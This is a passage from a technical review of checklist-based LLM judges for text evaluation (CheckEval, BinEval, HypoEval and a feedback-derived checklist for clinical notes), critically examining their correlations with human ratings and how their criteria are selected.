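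CheckEval's results may also be due to extra computation. A CheckEval score averages about 28 answers per dimension, so random mistakes partly cancel out, while a G-Eval score comes from a single answer. Lee and colleagues had Mistral-Large give three G-Eval ratings for each Topical-Chat reply and averaged them. The Spearman correlation stayed at 0.639, compared with 0.645 for CheckEval. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the two methods were already almost equal with that judge, and three ratings are far fewer than 28 answers. The test also measured only correlation, not whether averaging would make G-Eval's judges agree more.

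Two judges can agree on nearly all their answers without distinguishing any summary from the rest if almost every summary passes some items and fails others. The large judges agreed most on relevance, at 0.88, but CheckEval matched human relevance scores no better than G-Eval did. Relevance also raised the small judges' overall agreement to 0.24. They reached 0.67 on relevance but averaged 0.09 on the other three dimensions.

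People agreed much less on the relevance items. Three annotators with a background in evaluation research answered them for 100 summaries, and their kappa was 0.53. When Lee and colleagues added the three large judges to the group, kappa fell to 0.49. The six raters form 15 pairs: three of people, three of judges and nine mixed. If the judges agreed with one another as closely on these summaries as on the whole dataset, the mixed pairs must have had a kappa of only about 0.35. That would suggest the judges interpret the items similarly to one another but somewhat differently from people.

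### Which items the checklist needs

The same kind of annotators also reviewed the checklists and found that 93% of the augmented items for SummEval and 96% of those for Topical-Chat met the criteria for good questions. The filtered lists did worse, at 81% and 85%. The annotators would have removed one or two more items per dimension, mostly because those items overlapped with others. They gave identical answers only about two thirds of the time, so these percentages are approximate.

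Removing the extra items by hand made almost no difference to Mistral-Large's results. On Topical-Chat, its Pearson correlation fell from 0.645 to 0.641. On SummEval, its Spearman and Kendall correlations stayed the same to four decimal places, which is surprising, because dropping even a few items should change some pass rates. Taken at face value, these results mean that a few overlapping items do little harm to the ranking of texts, though heavier repetition might do more.

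Leaving out GPT-4o's filter also had little effect, as one would expect from a step that removed 10 of 228 items. Without augmentation, the average correlation fell from 0.48 to 0.46 on SummEval and from 0.55 to 0.53 on Topical-Chat. The human-written seed questions therefore provide most of the benefit. On SummEval, the 15 seed questions did nearly as well as the full 113 items. *RecurSE* (2026), a later study of LLM judges, also uses just 15 yes/no criteria from CheckEval for SummEval summaries.

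Weighting the items made ten of the twelve judges worse. Lee and colleagues fitted the weights by linear regression on a random 20% of SummEval and repeated this with five samples. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 9B improved, but Llama 3.1 8B, for example, fell from 0.43 to 0.38. A shortage of data probably hurt RocketEval's predictor, but it is a less convincing explanation here because the regression had about 320 summaries. Overlapping items could be one reason, because regression has difficulty dividing the weight between questions that usually get the same answer.

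A small experiment suggests that better answers from the judge would not be enough to reproduce the human ratings. When the annotators applied the whole checklist to 20 summaries, their pass rates had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with SummEval's original ratings, which came from other people rating each dimension as a whole. The large judges' pass rates correlated with the annotators' at 0.72 to 0.73. Lee and colleagues chose the 20 summaries to cover a wide range of quality, which tends to raise correlations, so these figures aren't comparable with those for the whole dataset.

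### Poor texts, long texts and new tasks

Lee and colleagues split the texts into those with human scores of at least 3 and those with lower scores, and averaged the correlations over the 12 judges. CheckEval had higher correlations than G-Eval in every dimension for texts that scored at least 3. For fluency in SummEval, for example, the correlation was 0.34 for CheckEval and 0.16 for G-Eval. This matters for evaluating newer models, whose outputs are mostly fluent and differ in small ways.

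On the poor texts, CheckEval did worse than G-Eval in a few cases, notably on fluency in SummEval and groundedness in Topical-Chat. The groundedness items were strict, so bad replies often got uniformly low scores. A reply that ignores the given fact and one that misstates it could both fail nearly every item, while a rating can still place one above the other. RocketEval's graded answers might restore some of these differences, but Lee and colleagues didn't test them.

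CheckEval questions the human scores for fluency. SummEval's definition covers formatting, capitalization and grammar, but its raters often seem to have given more weight to overall readability. A judge that applies the definition strictly would disagree with them.

Long texts cause a different problem. The first half of an essay may be clear and the second half confused, but the judge has to answer "yes" or "no" for the whole essay. The essay then gets the same answer as one that is clear throughout or one that is confused throughout. The summaries and replies in these tests were too short to show how often this happens. Lee and colleagues expect the problem to grow with texts two or three times as long.

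For each new task, someone also has to choose the dimensions, divide them and write the seed questions, and the researchers say it is hard to predict how long this takes. They suggest building a large database of questions from which software could assemble a suitable checklist. The method's results may also depend on how well people do this work, since CheckEval performed less well when Li, Li and Tan reimplemented it for their HypoEval paper.

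### BinEval: leaving the whole list to a model

*Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) also replaces ratings with yes/no questions for each dimension, but in its method, BinEval, a language model writes the whole list. NotesByLex's blog post on the paper, *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, describes the procedure. The model first summarizes the task description as explicit requirements, using a general prompt that is the same for every task. It then breaks each requirement into yes/no items and groups them by dimension. A judge answers every item independently, and the score for each dimension is its pass rate.

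BinEval's overall score pools all the items, so dimensions with longer checklists count for more. If CheckEval's SummEval checklists were combined this way, fluency would make up 31% of the score and coherence 20%.

With Claude as the judge, BinEval had an average Spearman correlation of 0.563 with human scores on SummEval, slightly higher than CheckEval's best result of 0.549 with Mistral-Large. This suggests that human-written seed questions may no longer be necessary, although the two methods used different judges, and a stronger judge could make up for a worse checklist. On QAGS, CheckEval did better, reaching a Pearson correlation of 0.668 with Mistral-Large, while Cho and colleagues report an average of 0.604 for BinEval.

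BinEval also did better than UniEval, an older method that asks one yes/no question per dimension. UniEval's fluency scores had almost no correlation with human scores. Together with CheckEval's result without augmentation, this suggests that most of the benefit comes from asking a handful of questions instead of one, and much less from increasing the number to 20 or 30. The evidence is indirect, since UniEval differs from both methods in other ways.

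Cho and colleagues also used the judge's answers to improve prompts, since the answers show which items went wrong. In one test on SummEval, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, revised its own judging prompt after seeing where its answers conflicted with human ratings. Its correlation with human ratings of fluency rose by 0.119. In another test, the revisions relied on disagreements with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, and the correlation for consistency rose by 0.136. Such revisions help when the instructions are unclear, but not when the model can't do the task.

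Both kinds of revision improved every dimension except relevance, which was also the only SummEval dimension where G-Eval with GPT-4 beat BinEval. The blog post suggests that relevance is too broad a judgment to split into independent checks. BinEval's result makes this explanation more plausible, because it can't be due to CheckEval's questions about terminology. To judge relevance, a reader has to weigh the points a summary includes against those it leaves out, but a pass rate gives a minor point as much weight as the main one.

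## Graded criteria learned from 30 human ratings: HypoEval

Li and colleagues introduced HypoEval in April 2025. Like CheckEval, it uses a corpus-wide list for each dimension, but its items are graded. Each item describes what a text must do to earn a score from 1 to 5, and the overall score is the mean of the scores on five items. A language model writes the items based on 30 texts that people have already rated, so the list can reflect how the raters scored as well as how the benchmark defines the dimension.

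### Why the items are graded

Li and colleagues argue that subjective qualities such as engagement are hard to split into small questions with clear answers. For example, a judge can easily check whether a story has a twist, but a twist is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a story engaging. Originality matters more, but often can't be judged with a clear yes or no.

A graded item keeps the broader question and describes the levels in between. In one HypoEval item for engagement, an entirely derivative story with a predictable plot gets a 1, a moderately creative one gets a 3, and one with unexpected twists and thought-provoking insights gets a 5. This partly addresses the complaint that nobody defines the difference between a 3 and a 4. The descriptions are still loose, though. On the same item, a 4 is for a "highly original story", which is not easy to tell from a 5.

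Graded items can also bundle several requirements. Llama 3.3 70B wrote an item for the relevance of news summaries that reserves a 5 for those that contain all the key information, are accurate, coherent, clear and concise, and use rhetorical devices effectively. A judge has no guidance on how to score a complete and accurate summary in plain prose. CheckEval would have split this item into several questions and probably assigned some of them to other dimensions.

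### How HypoEval writes and selects its criteria

The paper calls each graded item a "hypothesis", because it is a guess about what makes people give high or low scores. It is called a *criterion* here. For each dimension, the method works in five steps:

1. **Reading.** The researchers use Grok 3's search tool to find papers on the task, 15 for summaries and 10 for stories. The model that will write the criteria summarizes each paper.
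2. **First criteria.** The model reads five of the 30 rated texts together with the paper summaries and writes five criteria. A judge then scores the five texts on each criterion, and each criterion gets a *reward* that depends mainly on how close its scores are to the human ones.
3. **Learning from mistakes.** The judge scores the other 25 texts one at a time, using the ten criteria with the highest rewards. If enough of these criteria miss the human score by more than half a point, the text goes into a bank of badly predicted samples. When the bank holds ten texts, the model writes new criteria to explain them and refines these over six rounds, alternating between the texts and the literature. The method keeps up to 20 criteria and empties the bank.
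4. **Union.** The model writes another set of criteria from the literature alone, because the rewards can undervalue such criteria. It removes repeats from the two sets, and the method then draws up to ten criteria at random from each.
5. **Selection.** The method keeps the five criteria whose scores have the highest Pearson correlation with the human scores on the 30 texts.

To grade a new text, the judge considers each of the five criteria in a separate call, explains its reasoning and gives a score from 1 to 5.

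With the published settings, the third step can write new criteria at most twice, because each round uses up ten of the 25 texts. The half-point threshold is also strict. SummEval's human scores average three experts' ratings, so if the judge gives whole numbers, only the one nearest to the average counts as correct.

The reward has two parts:

reward = mean of [1 − (human score − criterion's score)² / 16] + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

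Here N is the number of training texts processed so far, and n is the number that this criterion has scored. The first part is 1 if the criterion always matches the human score and 0 if it is always off by four points, the largest possible error. The second part is an exploration bonus, which favors criteria that have scored few texts so that they can be tested more.

Suppose a new criterion has been used to score the first five texts. Its scores match the human scores on two texts, differ by one point on two, and differ by two points on one.

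- The squared errors add up to 6, so their mean is 1.2 and the first part is 1 − 1.2/16 = 0.925.
- The bonus is 0.5 × √(ln 5 / 5) = 0.284.
- The reward is 1.209.

The criterion now gives the sixth text a 2, while people gave it a 4.

- The squared errors add up to 10, so their mean is 1.67 and the first part falls to 0.896.
- The bonus falls to 0.5 × √(ln 6 / 6) = 0.273.
- The new reward is 1.169.

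If enough of the other leading criteria also miss, the sixth text goes into the bank.

The bonus can outweigh considerable inaccuracy. Once the method has processed 25 texts, a criterion that has scored only ten of them gets a bonus of 0.284, compared with 0.179 for one that has scored all 25. The difference is equivalent to a mean squared error of about 1.7, so a newer criterion that is typically off by 1.3 points would rank equal to an older one that has never been wrong.

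The last step uses each criterion's correlation with the human scores instead of its reward. Scoring every text one point too high lowers a criterion's reward but does not change its correlation.

### Results on summaries and stories

Li and colleagues tested HypoEval on two datasets of news summaries, SummEval (640 test summaries) and NewsRoom (210), and two of short stories written to a prompt, HANNA (660 test stories) and WritingPrompt-A (300). The texts are rated on dimensions such as empathy, surprise and likability, which gives 18 combinations of dataset and dimension. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote their own criteria and then judged with them.

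HypoEval's correlation with human scores was 11.86% higher than G-Eval's in relative terms, averaged over both judges and over Spearman and Pearson correlations. With Llama as the judge, for example, the average Pearson correlation was 0.60 for HypoEval and 0.53 for G-Eval. Among methods without large-scale training, HypoEval had the best Spearman correlation in 15 of the 18 settings with GPT-4o-mini and 13 with Llama. It also beat a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B by 11.95%, although that model was trained on at least three times as many human ratings.

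The table gives Pearson correlations with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, averaged from the paper's results for individual dimensions. "Unlearned criteria" are five graded criteria that the model wrote without seeing any human ratings or literature. The CheckEval column gives results for Li and colleagues' own version of that method.

| Dataset | G-Eval | CheckEval, rebuilt | HypoEval, unlearned criteria | HypoEval |
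|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| NewsRoom | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| HANNA | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| WritingPrompt-A | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| **All 18 dimensions** | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

HypoEval did slightly worse than G-Eval on SummEval because of two dimensions. Its correlation with human scores was 0.62 against G-Eval's 0.68 for consistency, and 0.35 against 0.48 for fluency. Li and colleagues attribute this to the clustering of human scores near 5 on these dimensions. When people gave all the summaries of an article the same score, they counted the correlation for that article as 1 for every method. This raises the reported correlations, narrows the differences between methods, and makes the figures hard to compare with those in other papers.

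Llama also did worse with HypoEval than with G-Eval on the grammar of stories, at 0.41 against 0.45, but GPT-4o-mini did better with HypoEval on both fluency and grammar. Fluency, consistency and grammar are among the less subjective dimensions, so Llama's results would fit the idea that graded criteria are mainly useful for matters of taste, but GPT-4o-mini's gains on fluency and grammar do not.

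More than a quarter of HypoEval's gain with Llama comes from the likability of stories, where its Pearson correlation was 0.51 and G-Eval's was only 0.19. Without this dimension, the overall gain falls from 11.8% to 8.6%.

Unlike G-Eval, HypoEval also has access to human ratings. Li and colleagues tried a simpler way to use such ratings by putting three rated texts in the judge's prompt. On NewsRoom, this raised Llama's average correlation to 0.65, more than halfway from G-Eval's result to HypoEval's. But on SummEval, the average was 0.52, lower than with either method.

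### What the human ratings add

Two further experiments each removed one part of the method. When the model wrote five criteria without any ratings or literature, the correlation with human scores fell by 7.25% on average. When the researchers merged the five learned criteria into one long criterion and asked for a single score, the correlation fell by 8.19%.

In the table, the unlearned criteria still beat G-Eval on every dataset except SummEval. With Llama, splitting a dimension into five graded criteria accounts for nearly half of the total gain, and learning from ratings and literature accounts for the rest. The experiment removed the ratings and the literature together, so it doesn't separate their contributions.

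Learning criteria from human ratings helped most for qualities that depend on taste, such as likability, where Llama's correlation was 0.36 with unlearned criteria and 0.51 with learned ones. But for a story's relevance to its prompt, both judges had a higher Spearman correlation with unlearned criteria on both story datasets. On HANNA, Llama's was 0.58 with unlearned criteria and 0.51 with learned ones. Relevance to a prompt may be simple enough that 30 ratings add more noise than information.

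The loss from merging the criteria is harder to interpret. The judge may have struggled to weigh five long descriptions at once, or the merged criterion may have done worse because a single score is coarser than a mean of five and more affected by random errors. Averaging five scores of the merged criterion could have separated these explanations, but the researchers report no such test.

Newer judges also seem to need some information from people. For *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the annotation guidelines of three benchmarks without access to human scores. Five judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. Clarifying a criterion helps judges read it the same way, but the human raters may have understood it differently.

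### Moving criteria between datasets, judges and prompts

Criteria learned on one dataset worked about as well on another for the same task. Li and colleagues swapped the criteria for coherence, fluency and relevance between SummEval and NewsRoom, and those for coherence and relevance between HANNA and WritingPrompt-A. The average change was less than 1% for both judges. With GPT-4o-mini, the fluency criteria learned on SummEval worked better on NewsRoom than those learned on NewsRoom itself (Spearman correlation of 0.70 against 0.67).

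Someone evaluating a new dataset of news summaries may therefore be able to skip the 30 ratings and use existing criteria. The researchers have published ready-made lists for summaries and stories. The result also suggests that HypoEval mostly learns how people judge summaries or stories in general, rather than the habits of one group of raters. However, the test left out dimensions that had no counterpart in the other dataset, including likability, where the human ratings made the most difference and raters are likely to disagree.

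The criteria also transferred between judges. Llama's correlations with human scores were 2.0% lower than GPT-4o-mini's when it used the criteria GPT-4o-mini had written, and GPT-4o-mini's were 1.37% higher than Llama's when it used Llama's criteria. But two judges can have similar correlations with human scores and still give the same text different scores. Li and colleagues don't report agreement between judges, the main advantage of CheckEval's yes/no items.

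HypoEval also tests whether the wording of the judging prompt matters. GPT-4o wrote ten variations of the prompt, and GPT-4o-mini used each one to grade the coherence of summaries and the engagement of stories. The range of Spearman correlations was 47.5% smaller with HypoEval than when the judge followed its own evaluation steps and gave a single score. The detailed criteria probably leave the judge less room to reinterpret coherence or engagement when the instructions change.

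### Does CheckEval do worse than G-Eval?

Li and colleagues, citing CheckEval and Check-Eval, write that yes/no checklists do not, on average, produce better results than methods like G-Eval. In their own tests, CheckEval often did worse than G-Eval. With Llama, CheckEval's Pearson correlation was lower than G-Eval's on 11 of the 18 dimensions, equal on one and higher on six. This seems to contradict the CheckEval paper, in which most judges did better with checklists.

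The cited papers give the claim little support. Li and colleagues cite the first version of CheckEval, a 2024 workshop paper in which Lee and colleagues graded a tenth of SummEval with GPT-4. CheckEval's average Spearman correlation was slightly lower than G-Eval's (0.620 against 0.632), but its Kendall correlation was slightly higher (0.493 against 0.483). CheckEval did better on consistency and fluency and worse on coherence and relevance. With only about 160 summaries, such small differences don't show that either method is better. Pereira and colleagues did report higher correlations for Check-Eval than for G-Eval.

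Li and colleagues' own test has a different problem. They had a language model write the whole CheckEval checklist from its own knowledge, because CheckEval's human-chosen sub-dimensions had not been released. Lee and colleagues had deliberately avoided generating the checklist this way.

The two papers also ran G-Eval differently. Lee and colleagues took a single answer from each judge. Li and colleagues stayed closer to the original method by using the probabilities of the possible scores with Llama and averaging 20 answers from GPT-4o-mini.

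Which of these differences matters more depends on the judge. The table compares average Spearman correlations on SummEval for two closely related judges.

| Method | Lee and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | Li and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| CheckEval | 0.46 | 0.48 |

With Llama, CheckEval did about equally well in both papers, even though a model wrote the whole list in one of them, but G-Eval did much better in Li and colleagues' version. CheckEval's advantage with Llama may therefore have depended on a weak version of G-Eval. With GPT-4o-mini, Li and colleagues' version of G-Eval did about as well as the 0.45 that Lee and colleagues had measured, but the rebuilt CheckEval did clearly worse than Lee and colleagues' 0.49. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues used only 40 of SummEval's 100 articles and counted tied articles as perfect correlations.

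HypoEval's tests therefore show that checklists written entirely by GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.3 70B often do worse than a carefully run G-Eval. They don't show this for checklists built on human-written seed questions. The result may not hold for stronger models either, since BinEval did about as well on SummEval with model-written checklists. The newer CheckEval paper prints its sub-dimensions and seed questions, so researchers could now repeat the SummEval comparison properly. For NewsRoom and the two story datasets, they would first have to write the seed questions.

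The rebuilt CheckEval can still be used to compare yes/no items with graded ones, because the unlearned graded criteria also come from the model's own knowledge. With Llama, the graded criteria had an average Pearson correlation of 0.56 and the yes/no items 0.47. The graded criteria did better on engagement (0.57 against 0.47) and surprise (0.38 against 0.23), as one would expect if subjective qualities are hard to split into yes/no questions. But the yes/no items did better on likability (0.48 against 0.36), which is at least as subjective.

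HypoEval's judge also reasons step by step about each criterion in a separate call, which may explain part of its advantage. Li and colleagues didn't test yes/no versions of their learned criteria, so it isn't known how much of HypoEval's success comes from the grades.

### Choosing the five best criteria one by one

HypoEval's last step chooses the five criteria with the highest individual correlations with the human scores, regardless of how the criteria relate to one another. If the best criterion has four close variants, the method may choose all five, and the final score will measure the same thing five times.

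A short calculation shows what this can cost. Suppose k criteria each have a correlation of r with the human scores and a correlation of c with one another, and their scores vary equally. The correlation between their mean and the human scores is then

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

The table applies this to two invented sets of five criteria.

| | Similar criteria | Different criteria |
|---|---|---|
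| Correlation of each with human scores | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Correlation with one another | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| **Correlation of their mean with human scores** | 0.57 | 0.65 |

HypoEval would choose the similar criteria because each is slightly better on its own, even though the different criteria would make a better list because their errors partly cancel out.

In the union step, a language model compares pairs of criteria and removes repeats, but the published examples suggest that a lot of overlap remains. Of five criteria for the coherence of summaries, three are about structure. One describes the overall organization, another defines only a score of 5, for exceptionally coherent and well-structured summaries, and the third defines only a score of 1, for poorly structured ones. The last two describe opposite ends of the same scale, and neither explains how to score an average summary, although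 the prompt called for a description of all five scores.

Overlap matters more here than in CheckEval's much longer lists, because each of HypoEval's five criteria makes up a fifth of the score.

The method could instead choose the criteria as a set, starting with the best one and repeatedly adding whichever most improves the correlation between the mean score and the human ratings. This would need no extra calls, because the judge has already scored all 30 texts on every criterion. But there are 15,504 ways to choose five criteria from 20, and with so few texts, some sets will look good by chance.

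Under the current rule, the order of the 20 candidates is already partly random, because with 30 texts a measured correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.73. Some of the criteria also had an advantage, because the model wrote them to explain the same texts that the method uses to select them. The method still does well on separate test texts, but that doesn't show that it finds the best five criteria.

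Selecting criteria by correlation can also discard ones that matter. Furuhashi and colleagues found that sensible items don't always correlate with human scores. With a small sample, this can happen because nearly every text meets the criterion. If all 30 summaries get a 5 for not reversing the meaning of the article, the correlation can't be calculated. A fault that occurs in one summary out of 50 has a 55% chance of not appearing in a sample of 30. HypoEval would then probably leave the criterion for that fault off its list, however serious the fault is.

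## One checklist distilled from users' feedback: clinical notes and InteractEval

HypoEval learns from 30 rated texts, whereas Zhou and colleagues used thousands of clinicians' comments on notes from an AI scribe, a program that drafts the medical record of a visit. They turned these comments into a corpus-wide checklist of 25 yes/no items. InteractEval, a method from 2024, also builds its checklists from comments, but it asks a few experts and language models to comment on sample texts.

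### From comments to candidate items

The comments came from users of a commercial scribe, who could rate each note from one to five stars and add a comment. Zhou and colleagues, most of whom worked at the scribe company Abridge, collected about 22,000 visits that had a rating and a comment of more than two words. They left out comments on other matters, such as recording problems.

They then focused on the *assessment and plan*, the part of the note that contains the diagnosis and the planned tests and treatments. About 7,700 comments concerned this part. The paper prints only invented examples of these comments, such as "Prefer past tense" (four stars) and "Covers everything I would have wanted to see" (five stars).

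GPT-4o couldn't process all the comments at once, so the researchers split them into eight batches of 900 to 1,000. For each batch, GPT-4o wrote short yes/no items, each meant to address several comments and apply to many kinds of visits. When applied to other notes, the items would catch the faults users had complained about and reward the strengths they had praised. This produced 97 candidate items.

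Because GPT-4o worked on each batch separately, it could write much the same item several times. To find repeats, the researchers converted every item into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when the meanings differ. They linked every pair of items with a similarity of at least 0.85, a threshold they chose by looking at the resulting groups, and GPT-4o rewrote each linked group as a single item. For example, it merged an item on whether the section clearly separates different medical issues with one on whether it is easy to read and keeps the patient's problems apart.

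If one item is similar to a second and the second to a third, all three become one item, even if the first and third have little in common. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't rigorously evaluated the merging and may have lost some nuances.

Another model, o3-mini, then marked the items that didn't apply to every visit and those that referred to parts of the note other than the assessment and plan. The judge would receive only that section and a transcript of the visit, so it couldn't answer questions about the rest of the note. Merging and filtering left 50 items.

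### Testing whether a judge can enforce an item

An item is useless if the judge answers "yes" however bad the note is. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested the *enforceability* of each item in three steps:

1. They randomly picked ten notes that passed the item from ACI-bench, a public set of 207 medical notes with transcripts.
2. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each note so that it would fail the item. For an item on correct pronouns, for instance, it could change "she" to "he".
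3. The judge answered the item again for each rewritten note.

An item's enforceability is the share of rewritten notes for which the judge answers "no". The researchers dropped the ten items that scored below 0.7, which left 40 with an average of 0.93. One dropped item was about avoiding unnecessary and speculative language. Clinicians may well care about this, but the judge couldn't reliably detect such language in the rewritten notes.

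The judge's "yes" may have been correct, though, because GPT-4.1-mini may have failed to add any speculative language. Zhou and colleagues didn't check the rewritten notes, so the test can't distinguish a bad item from a bad rewrite.

Ten notes are also a small sample for applying a threshold of 0.7. An item the judge can enforce 80% of the time has a 12% chance of scoring below the threshold, and one it can enforce only 60% of the time has a 38% chance of reaching it.

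The test also can't measure how many good notes the judge wrongly fails, because it starts with notes the judge has already passed. If a judge rejected most good notes on an item but answered "no" to all ten rewritten ones, the item would still get a perfect enforceability of 1.0.

### Choosing the best subset

The last step was to choose a subset of the 40 items that addresses as many comments as possible with little overlap. A language model read each comment with the list and marked the items that covered it. The researchers calculated two measures from these marks.

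*Coverage*, C, is the share of comments that at least one item covers. (An appendix instead divides the total number of marks by the number of comments, but that could exceed 1, so the reported values must follow the first definition.)

*Diversity*, D, depends on how far the items cover the same comments. If Fᵢ is the set of comments covered by item i, the overlap between two items is their Jaccard similarity, the number of comments that both cover divided by the number that at least one covers:

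Sᵢⱼ = |Fᵢ ∩ Fⱼ| / |Fᵢ ∪ Fⱼ|

D = 1 − (average of Sᵢⱼ over all pairs of items)

The score for a list of k items combines the two and subtracts a small penalty for length:

Score = αC + (1 − α)D − λk

Zhou and colleagues set α to 0.5, so coverage and diversity count equally, and λ to 0.0005.

Suppose there are ten comments and three items. The first item covers comments 1 to 4, the second covers 3 to 6, and the third covers 7 and 8. Together they cover eight of the ten comments, so C is 0.8. The first two items together cover six comments and have two in common, so their similarity is 0.33. The other two pairs have no comments in common, so the average similarity is 0.11 and D is 0.89. The score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.89 − 0.0015, or about 0.84.

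There are about 40 billion ways to choose 25 items from 40, too many to try, so the researchers used beam search, which builds lists step by step and keeps only the most promising at each stage. The score was best at 25 items. Zhou and Tan's library offers the merging, filtering, enforceability and selection steps as components that users can add to other methods.

For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote a baseline list of ten items without seeing any comments. The table gives the score of each list.

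| | Feedback list | Baseline list |
|---|---|---|
| Items (k) | 25 | 10 |
| Coverage (C) | 0.988 | 0.978 |
| Diversity (D) | 0.917 | 0.897 |
| 0.5C + 0.5D | 0.9525 | 0.9375 |
| Length penalty (0.0005k) | 0.0125 | 0.0050 |
| **Score** | 0.9400 | 0.9325 |

The feedback list scores higher by less than 0.01. It covers only about 77 more of the 7,700 comments, although it has 15 more items and GPT-4o wrote its items from these same comments. The length penalty halves its lead but is otherwise mild. If diversity stays the same, an extra item is worth adding once it covers about eight comments that no other item covers.

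A coverage of 0.978 also seems too high for the baseline list. None of its ten items concerns repetition or the order of information, while several items in the feedback list do, which suggests that clinicians often commented on them. The model that matched comments to items probably did so too loosely, for example by counting an item on a "clear and concise diagnosis" as covering any comment about wordiness. Coverage measured this way shows that an item is on a related topic, but a judge using the item might still miss the fault.

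### Overlap in the final checklist

Despite the merging step and the diversity term, some items in the final list clearly overlap. Item 12 is about avoiding duplicate or redundant statements, item 18 about leaving out extraneous information, and item 22 about being clear, concise and free of redundancy. A note that repeats a paragraph could fail all three. Items 10 and 24 both check the names and doses of medications, so a note with one wrong dose can fail both. Items 1 and 16 both concern organization, and items 15 and 20 both concern confusion between what the patient said and what the physician concluded.

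The embeddings probably missed these overlaps because the items differ in length and emphasis. For instance, item 22 combines three qualities, so its similarity to item 12 may have been below the 0.85 threshold.

The diversity measure also has weaknesses. It averages over all 300 pairs of the 25 items, so a few overlapping pairs hardly affect it. Even if items 12, 18 and 22 covered exactly the same comments, their three pairs would lower D by only 0.01 and the score by 0.005.

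Adding an exact copy of an item to a long list can improve the score. The items in the final list have an average similarity of 0.083. Suppose one of them shares no comments with the other 24. A copy of it would have a similarity of 1 with the original and 0 with the rest, or 0.04 on average. This is lower than 0.083, so the copy would raise D from 0.917 to 0.920 and the score, after the length penalty, by about 0.001.

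Jaccard similarity also understates the overlap between a broad item and a narrow one. If item 2 (whether the section covers all relevant issues) matched 2,000 comments and item 24 (medication details) matched 200 of those, their similarity would be only 0.1, even though item 24 would add nothing to coverage.

The filter for references to other parts of the note also missed items 3 and 7, which both mention the history of present illness. Item 3 is about whether medical conclusions are in the assessment and plan instead of the history, and the judge can't fully check this without seeing the history.

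### Tests against a list written without feedback

Zhou and colleagues conclude that their feedback list is better than the baseline at predicting ratings, detecting damaged notes and matching experts' preferences. They also call it more enforceable, but average enforceability is 0.92 for both lists, and the feedback list has more enforceable items only because it is longer. They don't specify in the text which model graded the notes, so it is hard to know how the results would change with a newer judge.

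The researchers first tested whether the items could predict star ratings. They took 1,113 one-star and 680 five-star comments and used the marks from the coverage step as input to a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that predicts which of two groups something belongs to. They fitted it on 80% of the comments and tested it on the rest. Accuracy was 0.70 with the feedback items and 0.62 with the baseline items.

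But 62% of these comments had one star, so the baseline items were no more accurate than always guessing one star. Their F1 score, averaged over the two ratings, was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for always guessing one star and 0.64 for the feedback items.

The test used users' comments as input and never involved grading a note. The marks recorded only which feedback items a comment concerned, not whether it was praise or a complaint, so "Covers everything I would have wanted to see" and a complaint about missing details would both match item 2. An accuracy of 0.70 means that unhappy users tended to mention different topics from happy ones, but it doesn't show that a note's pass rate predicts how many stars a clinician would give it.

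The feedback items had two further advantages. There were 25 of them, so the regression had more inputs than it did with the baseline's ten. GPT-4o had also written them from the same pool of comments, and Zhou and colleagues don't mention holding any comments back for this test.

The second test did use notes. The researchers damaged the notes in ACI-bench, for example by deleting, repeating or shuffling sentences, or inserting irrelevant ones from other notes. For 67 notes they also used existing versions of the assessment and plan with faults such as incorrect information, vague wording or missing steps. Compared with the original notes, scores fell by an average of 2.30 with the feedback list and 0.91 with the baseline.

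The paper doesn't give a unit for these figures, which affects how to interpret them. They can't be differences between pass rates expressed as fractions, because those never exceed 1. If they are numbers of items, a damaged note failed on average 2.30 more of the 25 items on the feedback list (9.2%) and 0.91 more of the 10 on the baseline (9.1%), so the two lists would be about equally sensitive. If they are percentage points, the feedback list is more sensitive, but damaging a note would lower its pass rate by only 2.3 points on average.

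The results for particular kinds of damage are more convincing. When sentences were repeated or shuffled within a section, the feedback score fell but the baseline score didn't change significantly. This fits the lists, since only the feedback list has items specifically about redundancy and section organization. It also confirms that the baseline's coverage of 0.978 was too high. Users' comments led to checks that GPT-4o had left out of its own ten items, although it might have included them if the researchers had asked for 25.

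One of the changes was a paraphrase by Gemini 1.5 Pro, which doesn't necessarily make a note worse. A lower score for a good paraphrase would be a false alarm, so a large drop in score isn't always a good sign.

The third test used 109 pairs of assessment and plan sections for which at least two clinical experts at the company had agreed on the preferred note. The preferred notes had a significantly higher average score than the others with the feedback list (p ≤ 0.05), but not with the baseline list.

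This doesn't show that the feedback list is significantly better than the baseline, because Zhou and colleagues didn't test the difference between the two lists. The baseline's ten items also make ties more likely. The researchers compared average scores, so their test doesn't establish how often the list would pick the note that experts prefer. They also mention poor agreement between raters as a limitation of such preference data.

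None of the three tests separates the effect of using feedback from the effect of having a longer list. A fairer comparison would use lists of equal length. The selection step could choose ten of the 40 remaining items to make a shorter feedback list, and GPT-4o could write a 25-item list without the comments.

The study also can't show whether a shared checklist is better than a separate one for each note, because the baseline is corpus-wide too. An instance-specific alternative already existed in *Consultation Checklists* (2022), where people first create a checklist and then use it as a common reference to assess the quality of a medical note. *Consultation Checklists* found good agreement between annotators, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test such lists. A separate list could name the drug and dose discussed in a particular visit, while the shared list can only require that medication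 details be accurate, so the judge has to find them in the transcript.

A checklist built from feedback can miss faults that users don't report. A clinician who overlooks an invented symptom won't complain about it, and if nobody mentions wrong pronouns, the list may have no item on them. The comments also reflect the faults the software had when they were written. A newer version may have different faults, and the researchers haven't yet built a way to update the list as new comments arrive.

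### InteractEval: experts and models think aloud

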